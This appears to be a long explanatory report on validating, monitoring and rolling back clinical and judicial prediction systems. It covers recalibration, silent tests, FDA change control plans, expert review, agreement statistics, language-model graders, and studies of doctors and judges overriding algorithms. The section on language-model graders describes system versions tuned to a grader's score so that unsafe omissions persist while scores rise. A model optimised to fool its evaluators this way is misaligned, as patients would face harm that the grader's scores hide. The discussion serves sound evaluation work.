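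Recalibration would keep the two groups in the same order, but it can still stop useful treatment, as yearly refitting did in the earlier ward example. If the fall from 10% to 6% in the recalibration example had come from successful treatment rather than better health, shifting the intercept would turn off the alerts that had been protecting high-risk patients.

Leaving treated patients out of the training data does not solve this, because they are usually the sickest. Adjusting for treatment afterwards is not easy either. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that in sepsis, an early response to an alert can simultaneously change the patient's physiology, the tests that doctors order and the link between inputs and outcome. The safest training data come from wards or periods in which staff did not see the output. Where no such data exist, the hospital has to estimate untreated risk with the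 methods described earlier. It should at least do this before accepting an update that lowers the predicted risk of patients whom staff routinely treat.

### Restricting use and withdrawal

If a model fails only on images from a new scanner, the hospital can block its output for that scanner and keep using it for the others. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose choosing such responses in advance. A hospital would restrict a system's use if errors in one patient group exceeded a set limit. If referrals exceeded a clinic's capacity, it would change the threshold or use the system for a narrower set of patients. It would withdraw the system after serious or repeated harm. They leave the limits to each hospital and acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the scheme prospectively.

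*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital that temporarily switched off a sepsis model after it produced 43% more alerts during the COVID-19 pandemic. It also describes an early-warning score at two Duke University hospitals that generated 175,357 alerts. Nurses ignored 86% of them, and neither deaths nor transfers to intensive care changed significantly. A system like that is a candidate for withdrawal even if its accuracy has never declined.

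Before switching a system off, the hospital needs a substitute, such as more frequent checks by nurses, because staff may have come to rely on the alerts. It should also keep calculating scores in the background. The system doesn't influence outcomes recorded during a suspension, so they are unusually good data for recalibration or retraining. A later section discusses who may order a suspension.

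### Silent tests and rollback

In a silent test, the new version scores the same patients as the old one, but staff see only the old version's output. This catches software faults, unexpected numbers of alerts and poor calibration before they affect care.

Comparing the two versions' accuracy is harder, because staff are still acting on the old one. Suppose each version flags 50 patients whom the other does not. Without treatment, 20 of the patients flagged only by the old version would deteriorate, as would 14 of those flagged only by the new one. Staff treat the old version's patients and prevent 10 deteriorations, so the records show 10 deteriorations in that group and 14 in the other. The new version then appears to find four more deteriorating patients than the old one, although it finds six fewer of the patients who would deteriorate without treatment. A fair comparison needs either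 a ward where both versions run without staff seeing their output, or a correction for the effect of treatment.

A silent test also cannot show how staff will respond to the new alerts, so the first release should be small. The hospital should decide beforehand which results would make it reverse the release, for example more than 250 alerts per 1,000 patients or a sensitivity below 50%.

Returning to the previous version, known as rollback, requires a saved copy of the model, its thresholds, its code for preparing inputs and data in the format it expects. If the laboratory has changed its units in the meantime, the old version may fail. Running it silently for a few months after the update is released keeps it usable. Rollback undoes a bad update, but it doesn't fix the drift that set off the original alarm, because that drift affected the old version.

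### Predetermined change control plans

American manufacturers of medical devices generally need new FDA authorisation before they significantly change a product. A predetermined change control plan lets them get certain changes authorised in advance. The FDA's current recommendations for these plans are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024 and is not legally binding.

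The manufacturer submits the plan with the product. According to Vecchione's summary in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan has to describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their effects. Rotalinti and colleagues add that it includes a procedure for reversing updates that worsen performance. For example, the maker of a sepsis alert might specify that it will recalibrate the intercept whenever the ratio of observed to expected cases falls below 0.8, test the recalibrated model on new records from five hospitals, and release it only if sensitivity stays above 60%.

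Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a separate authorisation for each, provided it follows the plan's methods and tests. A change outside the plan, such as extending an adult sepsis alert to children, would still need a new submission if it were significant. Plans are well suited to recalibration and routine retraining, where the manufacturer knows in advance what it will alter. They are less helpful when someone other than the manufacturer makes the change. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* (2026) notes that many generative products rely on another company's AI, which that company may update after the device is on sale.

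The plan also does not show that an update suits a particular hospital. An update that passes tests on pooled records from five hospitals may still produce too many alerts at a sixth, as the different sepsis thresholds at Michigan and Emory suggest. The hospital therefore has to find out when a new version is coming, test it silently on its own patients, reset its threshold and tell staff what has changed. If the manufacturer installs updates automatically, the hospital should settle in its contract how much notice it will get and whether it can return to the previous version. Such plans cover only medical devices, so a court that uses a risk assessment would have to write comparable terms into its own agreement with the developer.

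## The case for validation by doctors, judges and other domain decision-makers

"Validating the results" covers four tasks, and the case for giving them to domain decision-makers (the professionals who decide with the system's help) is stronger for some than for others. Suppose a hospital agrees to reverse an update if it produces more than 250 alerts per 1,000 patients. Choosing that limit requires knowledge of the ward, while anyone with access to the database can count the alerts.

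| Task | On a ward | In a court |
|---|---|---|
| Define a good outcome and a tolerable error | Decide that one missed deterioration is as bad as nine false alerts | Decide whether a missed hearing counts if the defendant appears the next day |
| Judge one recommendation | Decide whether this patient's alert is right | Decide whether to release this defendant as recommended |
| Review a sample | Read 200 patient files and mark the wrong recommendations | Read 200 case files and do the same |
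| Measure accuracy across many cases | Calculate sensitivity from a year's records | Calculate how often released defendants with each score missed court |

### Context, and the few cases each expert sees

Doctors and judges have knowledge that decision-support software lacks. The decision-makers interviewed for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) often prioritized their own expertise, partly because years of practice had given them context that models lack. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, describe managers who found this gap when they evaluated AI tools. The labels used to measure the tools' accuracy recorded what experts had concluded, but not how they dealt with uncertainty. For example, a radiologist who is unsure about a scan might compare it with an older one or call the referring doctor, but the label would record only the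 final conclusion.

This is a good reason to have domain decision-makers judge individual recommendations and review samples. They can also help define outcomes, since a nurse who runs a programme for very ill patients is well placed to notice that a system ranks them by cost.

Domain expertise does not help with measuring accuracy, because each expert sees too few cases. Suppose a doctor sees ten flagged patients a month, and the system's positive predictive value for deterioration falls from 30% to 15%. Ignoring the effects of treatment, the doctor would see at most one flagged patient deteriorate in 54% of months after the fall, but also in 15% of months before it. A hospital can pool every doctor's cases in a log, but whoever analyses the log needs statistics more than clinical experience.

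Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, proposed a similar division of work. They interviewed twelve criminal investigators at a British law enforcement agency about a system under development. In their design, investigators check the output and update the categories the system predicts, while a data scientist monitors overall performance. The interviews record what investigators expected, so they are not evidence that the division works. Investigators may also see their role differently from judges.

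### Responsibility, and the lack of time and training

People who answer for a decision have a strong claim to check the advice behind it. A patient can sue a doctor over a treatment, and a higher court can overturn a judge's order, but the system's developer does not sign either decision. *VITAL* (2026), based on interviews with 18 specialists in drug development and related fields, reports that accountability for deploying an AI system cannot rest with technical teams alone.

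However, someone responsible for a decision may not be able to evaluate the system that supports it. If two clinicians each review 200 files at 15 minutes per file, they will need 100 hours between them. Some organisations also have few people who can do the work. *Fountain* (2023), on software that recommends responses to manufacturing risks, relied on three volunteer experts for detailed feedback because so few employees could judge the recommendations. A doctor without statistical training may also mistake successfully treated patients for false alerts.

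But being responsible for decisions gives people no reason to do the calculations themselves. They can leave these to an analyst, just as a doctor leaves a blood test to the laboratory, and still insist on seeing the results and refuse to use a system whose results are missing or poor. Their responsibility does support a right to judge each recommendation and to approve the system's use.

### Value judgments, and disagreement among experts

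Data cannot settle how many false alerts are worth one early warning. An engineer who sets the alert threshold makes that decision, even if nobody notices, but has no professional standing to make it. Domain decision-makers have a stronger claim to this decision than to any other part of validation.

Validation by domain decision-makers is difficult because they disagree with each other. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, cite an audit in which three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to 124 consultations. The urologists showed only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on whose judgment served as the reference.

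Letting engineers choose the threshold would only hide the disagreement. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest treating two kinds of dispute differently. If reviewers disagree about whether a note includes an instruction to seek emergency care, one of them is wrong, and another reviewer can settle it. If they disagree about whether the note is complete enough, both may have defensible reasons, and the hospital should keep both ratings. Disputes about a threshold are more like the second kind, but the ward can use only one threshold, so a named group has to choose it before seeing the results.

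The group making this choice should probably include more than doctors. Patients are harmed when a deterioration is missed, and more defendants go to jail when a court decides to tolerate very few missed hearings. The argument from values is a good reason to keep the choice away from developers, but a weaker reason to leave it to professionals alone.

### Distance from the seller, and attachment to existing practice

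A company that sells a system profits from a favourable evaluation. Epic reported better accuracy for its first sepsis model than outside researchers later measured. Whatever explains that gap, a hospital has good reason to want an accuracy figure from someone other than the vendor.

Doctors and judges have interests of their own. One participant in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* admitted to "a little bit of bias" in favour of writing everything personally. Experts may also fear for their jobs, sometimes with reason. For *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran spent four years observing AI developers at a multinational fashion company. The staff who allocated stock to shops willingly helped the developers improve a sales forecast. The forecast worked so well that by December 2023 the company employed about half as many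 allocation staff. Their willingness to help suggests that experts do not always protect existing practice, but colleagues who saw staff numbers fall may be less helpful next time.

Blinding solves part of the problem, because a reviewer who does not know whether a colleague or a computer wrote a recommendation cannot favour the colleague. Recorded outcomes provide another check if they account for the effect of treatment. Neither prevents experts from choosing an outcome measure that makes current practice look good. Evaluators also don't need a medical degree to be independent of the seller, so the argument for independence alone supports using any independent evaluator, a possibility that a later section discusses.

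### The Expert Validation Framework

*The Expert Validation Framework (EVF)* (Gren and Dobslaw, 2026) presents a four-stage framework for generative AI in fields such as finance, law and human resources. Under this framework, technical staff support domain experts but cannot override them on whether an answer is correct in the experts' field.

1. Specification. Experts define the system's scope and what counts as an acceptable answer. HR experts might forbid certain explanations of policy, even accurate ones, unless the system also tells the employee to consult a specialist.
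2. Knowledge foundation. Experts collect and maintain the documents from which the system draws its answers. If they disagree about a policy, they have to settle it here.
3. Validation. The system proposes test cases, and the experts correct them and add their own. For a hospital's intake forms, it might ask whether to test children whose parents are divorced. Gren and Dobslaw say that a system typically needs three to five rounds to meet the experts' standards.
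4. Monitoring. Experts spot-check answers and review complaints, and every fault they find becomes a new test case.

The evidence for the framework comes from its two designers' experience. They report, for example, that answers improved substantially when one HR deployment replaced badly formatted documents with clean ones, but they give no figures. They did not compare the framework with validation by engineers, and they acknowledge that it needs further assessment.

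Their experience does show the shortage of skills. Many domain experts did not know how to manage a set of tests or track versions, and technical staff could not tell a good answer from a bad one. Gren and Dobslaw recommend hiring experts who are comfortable with technology and building tools that require no programming. A large company may be able to do this, but a county court with a handful of judges probably can't.

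The rule is also awkward when outcomes contradict the experts. Suppose the doctors on a ward are sure that confused patients are in little danger, but records show that 20% of them deteriorated during a period without alerts. An analyst who points this out is challenging the experts on a medical question, and should be allowed to. A sensible version of the rule would give experts the last word on what counts as a good outcome and on answers that cannot be checked against outcomes, but would not let them overrule a sound measurement.

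### Who counts as an expert

Having experts decide works only if the experts are well chosen. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 machine-learning papers with terms such as "domain expert" or "non-expert" in their titles. In 51 of them, the researchers gave no explicit criterion for who qualified. One paper's "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. When researchers did give a criterion, it was usually a qualification or a job, and they rarely looked for knowledge gained in other ways.

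The review also found that developers seldom ask experts for the help experts are best able to give. Experts mostly labelled data, supplied facts or tried out finished systems. In just four instances, they helped with the first of the four tasks, which is deciding what the system should predict and how people should use it. The review searched only titles, so these counts may not be typical of the whole field.

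Well-qualified experts from different groups may want different things. The developers whom Narayanan and colleagues observed also built a tool for scheduling shop staff. Store managers, district managers and the finance department all had a say in scheduling, and they disagreed about what the tool should do. The developers had no authority over any of them. Under pressure to deliver, the developers adopted the finance department's target for payroll costs, largely because that department had been the most involved. In a trial at 20 shops, store managers mostly ignored the tool, and it had no measurable effect on revenue or costs. The company scrapped it in November 2023.

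A hospital could easily make the same mistake by asking its quality department to approve an alert that ward nurses will have to answer. It first needs to decide whose judgment counts for which task. Narayanan and colleagues recommend giving developers some formal authority, such as a deadline for experts to respond to meeting requests. This is compatible with Gren and Dobslaw's rule, because developers can be entitled to an expert's time without having any say in the expert's verdict. The recommendation is based on two projects at one company, neither in medicine or law.

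### Reviewing free-text recommendations

Expert review matters most when a system writes its recommendation in sentences, because written advice can't be checked against the patient's outcome the way a predicted risk can. Treatment advice has no single correct version, and it can omit an important warning even when every sentence is accurate. Reviewers therefore need written criteria, such as whether the advice fits the patient's other drugs and whether it includes when to seek emergency care.

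They also need two samples, one drawn at random from all recommendations and one from a high-risk group. Suppose a system writes 10,000 recommendations a month, 500 of them about blood thinners. Clinicians read 200 drawn at random from the whole month and find 4 unsafe, or 2%. They read another 200 drawn from those about blood thinners and find 24 unsafe, or 12%. The random sample estimates the overall rate, and the high-risk sample finds more errors per hour of reading. Pooling the two samples gives 7%, which is too high for the system overall and too low for blood thinners. Even if the random sample had contained no unsafe recommendations, the true overall rate could be as high as 1.5%, or 150 unsafe recommendations a month.

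At least two clinicians should read each recommendation without seeing the other's rating or any automated verdict. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. If the clinicians disagree, a third decides by a method set in advance, and the hospital keeps the original ratings. Abou Mrad and colleagues add that someone should recheck a random sample of the cases where the clinicians agree, because both can make the same mistake.

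Expert ratings are opinions. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used a panel of experts to score treatment plans, but it describes the scores as an imperfect proxy for whether patients would survive. If a relevant outcome exists, the hospital should record it alongside the expert ratings.

### Agreement that hides missed errors

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases that two raters label alike, but it is uninformative when unsafe recommendations are rare. In an example from Abou Mrad and colleagues, clinicians consider five of 100 notes unsafe. Two automated graders each agree with the clinicians on 95 notes, even though one passes every note and the other catches all five unsafe notes and raises five false alarms.

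Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The second grader labels 10% of notes unsafe and the clinicians label 5% unsafe. Chance agreement is therefore 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86, and κ = (0.95 − 0.86) / 0.14 = 0.64. For the first grader, chance agreement is 0.95 and κ is 0. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently from κ and is intended for cases where one label is rare.

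| | First grader | Second grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.64 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Unsafe notes caught | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The useless grader gets a slightly higher AC1. Kappa distinguishes the two graders here, but it can also be low simply because nearly all the labels are the same. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found this pattern for two weak models whose answers were mostly wrong, with high raw agreement but lower chance-corrected agreement. A hospital should therefore always report how many unsafe recommendations the reviewers or graders caught and missed.

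A validation report should give the agreement between reviewers separately for each criterion. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts who rated emotional-support replies reached a kappa of 0.80 on a criterion called Soothe but only 0.40 on one called Endorse. Even high agreement may not show that the ratings are correct, since two reviewers trained in the same way can make the same mistake. *Beyond Agreement* (2025) makes this argument about education and proposes judging labels of tutors' actions partly by whether they help to improve learning.

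### Language models as graders

Clinicians cannot read everything such systems write. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, one vendor's product drafts notes for more than a million medical encounters a week. Reading 1% of those notes, at five minutes each, would take about 21 full-time reviewers. Many developers and researchers therefore have a language model grade the text against the clinicians' criteria.

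*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies that used language models as graders. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the other 36 used a median of three. The models' agreement with human raters was highest for structured work such as checking documentation (0.82 to 0.93), lower for semi-structured assessments (0.64 to 0.79) and lowest for complex reasoning (0.47 to 0.71). These ranges combine different statistics, so the ranking of the three kinds of task is more reliable than the size of the differences between them.

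On complex reasoning, physicians agree with each other no better than models agree with them. The review gives figures for two large medical benchmarks. On HealthBench, which involved 262 physicians, agreement was measured by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two possible labels. It ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 between model and physician, and from 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians. On MedHELM, which involved 49 clinicians, the intraclass correlation (where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.47 between a panel of models and the clinicians, and 0.43 among the clinicians. A model that agrees with doctors as often as they agree with each other may still make different, and perhaps more dangerous, mistakes.

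*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared graders on five tasks for which 11 physicians had scored answers from clinicians and AI models. The table shows how closely the physicians' scores agreed with one another and with those of the best of three leading models. The models tested were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, all of which now have successors.

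| Task | Between physicians | Best model with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis in published case conferences | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Reasoning in online teaching cases | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Diagnosis of real emergency patients | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| "Landmark" diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Management of difficult cases | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

No model was best throughout, and a hospital that picked one without checking could have chosen badly. On the landmark cases, Gemini reached 68%, while Claude and GPT-5 reached 28% to 30%. After training on between 2 and 46 physician-scored cases per task, a much smaller model matched the physicians' level of agreement on three of the five tasks, so a few dozen careful reviews can be enough. A model of that size can also run on a hospital's own computers.

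A grader that imitates physicians also reproduces the faults in their scoring scheme. GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the available marks on four of five management questions after reading about the first 40 words of a case. Buckley and colleagues suspect that the questions reveal too much and that the scoring schemes give marks for good guesses.

Other comparisons of AI and human graders have produced conflicting results. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that a panel of models matched the main expert panels better than a second group of human experts did, but the second group rescored only 30 cases, while the models scored 300. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites two studies with less favorable results for AI graders. In one, the ratings of more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI graders. In the other, the best of five graders reproduced clinicians'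 ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining the graders helped little. *AI Consilium* concludes that physicians should remain the main reference and that a grader should earn trust on each criterion separately.

Some errors are especially hard for these graders to detect. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that, across eight designs, graders noticed added or altered facts but were little better than chance at telling an intact note from one with a fact removed. Having the grader check each fact in the transcript against the note partly fixed this. In an evaluation of a decision-support system for children's care, graders that had to pass or fail each answer passed 89% to 100% of those that physicians had rated unsafe. Results also depend on how the grader's instructions are worded. In an audit of three commercial note-writing systems, changing only the instructions raised the share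 of suspected errors the grader confirmed from 9% to 79%.

### Graders whose verdicts alter care

A grader's mistakes do more damage when people act on its scores. Suppose a note-writing system omits the advice to return to hospital if chest pain comes back, and the grader does not check for it. If the developer tries many versions of the system's instructions and keeps the one with the highest score, the omission may persist or become more common while the scores improve. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore regard a grader whose scores decide which version is deployed as part of the treatment under test. In one experiment they cite, new instructions cut unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points as measured by one grader and 13.1 points as measured by another. The new instructions also cut correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

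Before such a change reaches patients, they would have clinicians compare the new version with the old on cases not used in development. The clinicians should not have helped build the grader or choose the version, and should not know which version wrote each text or how the grader scored it. If the developer uses the results to revise the system, the next comparison needs fresh cases.

Their article is a perspective with no new data, and they say their requirements still need testing. Nineteen of its 66 references are preprints, and one of its authors co-founded a company in this field. Their central demand is that the evidence for a change should not come only from the grader that guided it. This follows from the ordinary rule against testing a model on its training data.

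Graders can also drift, for instance when a vendor updates the underlying model. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a consumer service that collects about 300 new human ratings a week during tests and retrains its graders when their scores no longer match people's ratings. For hospitals, Abou Mrad and colleagues propose a cumulative-sum chart of how often clinicians disagree with the grader on audited cases. An alarm could mean that the grader, the system or the mix of patients has changed. Rescoring an old set of clinician-labelled cases with the grader helps to identify the cause, because different scores on the same text suggest that the grader has changed. If the grader blocks unsafe text, the hospital should check that its fallback works before switching the grader off.

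## How reliably doctors and judges catch wrong recommendations

A hospital or court that lets professionals judge each recommendation relies on them to notice the wrong ones. Researchers have tested this by deliberately giving doctors faulty advice and by comparing judges' decisions with the algorithmic recommendations they overrode. The most favourable result comes from an American child-welfare office, where a software fault provided an unplanned test.

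A wrong diagnosis is easier to identify than a wrong risk score. A patient with a correctly predicted 30% risk of deterioration will usually stay well, so one patient's outcome can't show whether the score was right. A score is plainly wrong if the software calculated it from faulty inputs. Otherwise, researchers have to compare the results of many decisions.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when available information shows that it is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, divide it into omission errors, such as missing a sick patient because no alert appeared, and commission errors, such as ordering a needless test because the software recommended it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to ignore useful advice after seeing the system make a mistake. A doctor who ignored the software completely would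 make no commission errors but gain nothing from it.

### Doctors given wrong advice

For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked hospital clinicians in 13 states to diagnose nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. A standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with no AI. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop.

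The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the AI's explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These should have shown clinicians that the AI was faulty, but apparently they either did not study the explanations or did not conclude that the prediction was unreliable.

That survey ended in January 2023, before doctors had much experience with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on how to use and question such models. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors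 into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the average across all six understates the effect of a wrong recommendation. If the errors did not affect the other three cases, the loss in the cases that contained them was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so it matters little that ChatGPT-4o has since been superseded. A more serious limitation is that the comparison group received correct advice rather than none, so the difference combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. Other studies, including Jabbour and colleagues',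 do find harm compared with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below its starting level.

Experience helps doctors catch wrong recommendations, but not enough to make them reliable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives figures for the mammography study mentioned in the previous section. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating. The suggestions were correct for the first ten, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

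| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers made the suggestions, but the radiologists believed they came from a new AI product. In a hospital, radiologists would also use a real product for months and might learn where it fails.

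Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring but less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial that checked whether doctors copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had received an assessment from those of doctors who had not, so the doctors evidently did not copy the chatbot's text wholesale. But the researchers planted no errors, and doctors who ignored all of the chatbot's advice, good or bad, would have produced the same result.

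Doctors sometimes fail to follow good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well on its own. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that on complex medical reasoning tasks, AI systems alone can outperform people who use the same systems. Warning doctors more forcefully about AI errors could therefore make them less likely to follow wrong advice but more likely to reject good advice.

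### Judges who override bail recommendations

Researchers cannot plant errors in real bail cases, so they compare judges' overrides with what the algorithm would have achieved. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

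1. Record each judge's release rate, and the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again.
2. Find the risk score below which the algorithm would release the same share of defendants.
3. Estimate how many of the defendants below that score would miss court or be rearrested if released. Judges detained some of them, so the researchers fill in the missing outcomes by comparing lenient and strict judges, as described earlier.
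4. Subtract the algorithm's rate from the judge's.

For example, if a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants and 144 of them miss court or are rearrested, her rate is 18%. If releasing the 800 defendants with the lowest scores would have led to 120 such cases, or 15%, her overrides have raised the rate by 3 percentage points. Holding the release rate fixed separates skill from leniency. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does, and overrides it only to release more people, would have the same rate as the algorithm.

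On average, the judges' rate was 2.4 points, or about 15%, higher than the algorithm's. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges chose their overrides no better than at random.

The better judges resembled the rest in demographics, politics and experience, although far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar in the data. To find the source of their advantage, the researchers built a second algorithm that predicted these judges' release decisions from the information available to the first. The judges outperformed this second algorithm, which suggests that they used relevant facts that neither algorithm had. The weaker judges did worse than an algorithm that predicted their own decisions, so whatever else they considered mostly added noise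 to those decisions.

Some of that noise had identifiable sources. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to aggravating factors that court staff had noted. The weaker judges also relied more on cash bail, while the better judges more often imposed conditions such as treatment for addiction. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker judges to demographic factors such as race.

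These results depend on judges considering only the risk of a missed hearing or new arrest, as the city's rules require. A judge who also cared about something else would look unskilled by this measure. Angelova and colleagues found similar results for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants, which makes it less likely that other aims explain the findings. The judges also had few chances to learn anything that the software lacked. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. Judges who question defendants at length might do better.

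### Randomised trials of a bail assessment

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether seeing the Public Safety Assessment improved a judge's decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) was the first analysis. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, later compared 943 cases in which the judge did not see the assessment with 948 in which the judge did. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. Seeing the assessment reduced the share of decisions that differed from its recommendation from 30.1% to 24.5%.

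The researchers counted two kinds of wrong decision: cash bail for someone who would have caused no trouble without it, and a signature bond for someone who then caused trouble. The first kind can't be counted directly, because nobody sees what defendants given cash bail would have done without it. Randomisation avoids this problem. Suppose each group has 100 defendants, of whom an unknown number N would cause no trouble if released without cash bail.

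- In the group without the assessment, the judge releases 70 people and 14 cause trouble. The other 56 do not, so N − 56 people received needless bail, and the total number of errors is N − 56 + 14 = N − 42.
- In the group with the assessment, the judge releases 72 people and 14 cause trouble. The total is N − 58 + 14 = N − 44.

Random assignment makes N the same in both groups, apart from chance, so the assessment prevented two errors whatever N is. In the real trial, however, the judge's error rate was the same with and without the assessment. Following the assessment automatically would have done significantly worse than the judge for missed hearings and new violent offences, mainly because it recommended needless bail more often.

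The Dane County findings seem to contradict those from the mid-Atlantic city, where the algorithm beat most judges, because the two studies compared different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which tests how well judges and the algorithm rank defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared recommendations as the court received them, which also reflect the threshold for bail. In cases where the judge did not see the assessment, it recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants and the judge imposed it on 25%. An algorithm can rank people better than a judge and still give worse recommendations if its designers set the threshold too low.

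In Utah, by contrast, judges were harsher than the assessment recommended, so whether judges soften or toughen its recommendations depends on the court. *Man and machine* concludes that such systems have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Risk scores in sentencing

In 2002, Virginia gave its judges a risk score for felony sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response but systematically deviated from the recommendations. They detected no gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment from the score. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that defendants with high scores received longer sentences, those with low scores received shorter ones, and judges used the scores less over time.

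Much of the deviation concerned age. The 2019 version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* reports that judges were systematically lenient with young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. Those overrides would be mistakes if the only aim were to prevent new crimes, but a judge may reasonably think that a 19-year-old deserves a shorter sentence than an older person who committed the same crime. Even with this leniency, young defendants fared worse after the change. According to the Washington Informer's account of the research, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences grew 12% longer relative to those of older defendants.

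A study of sentencing in Maryland gives more direct evidence on whether judges notice mistakes, because human error had made some recommendations wrong. According to a summary by De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

### Call workers who did not follow faulty scores

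The strongest evidence for human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers at its child-welfare hotline decide whether a report of neglect or abuse needs an investigation. In August 2016, the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child would be placed outside the home or reported again. If the placement score was 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

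A software fault made some database queries wrongly return zero, so the screen sometimes showed a score that was too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores the workers should have seen. They analysed 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out those that the law required the county to investigate.

Workers used the score. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the change, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among cases whose correct score called for mandatory investigation. Yet workers did not rely on the displayed score alone. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. The two rates would have been the same if workers had used only the displayed score. When investigation should have been mandatory, they were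 just as likely to investigate even if the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

The investigators' later findings support the workers' choices. Among investigated families with scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for services for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Opening a case is also a professional judgement, not proof of danger, and the county made that judgement only for families it investigated.

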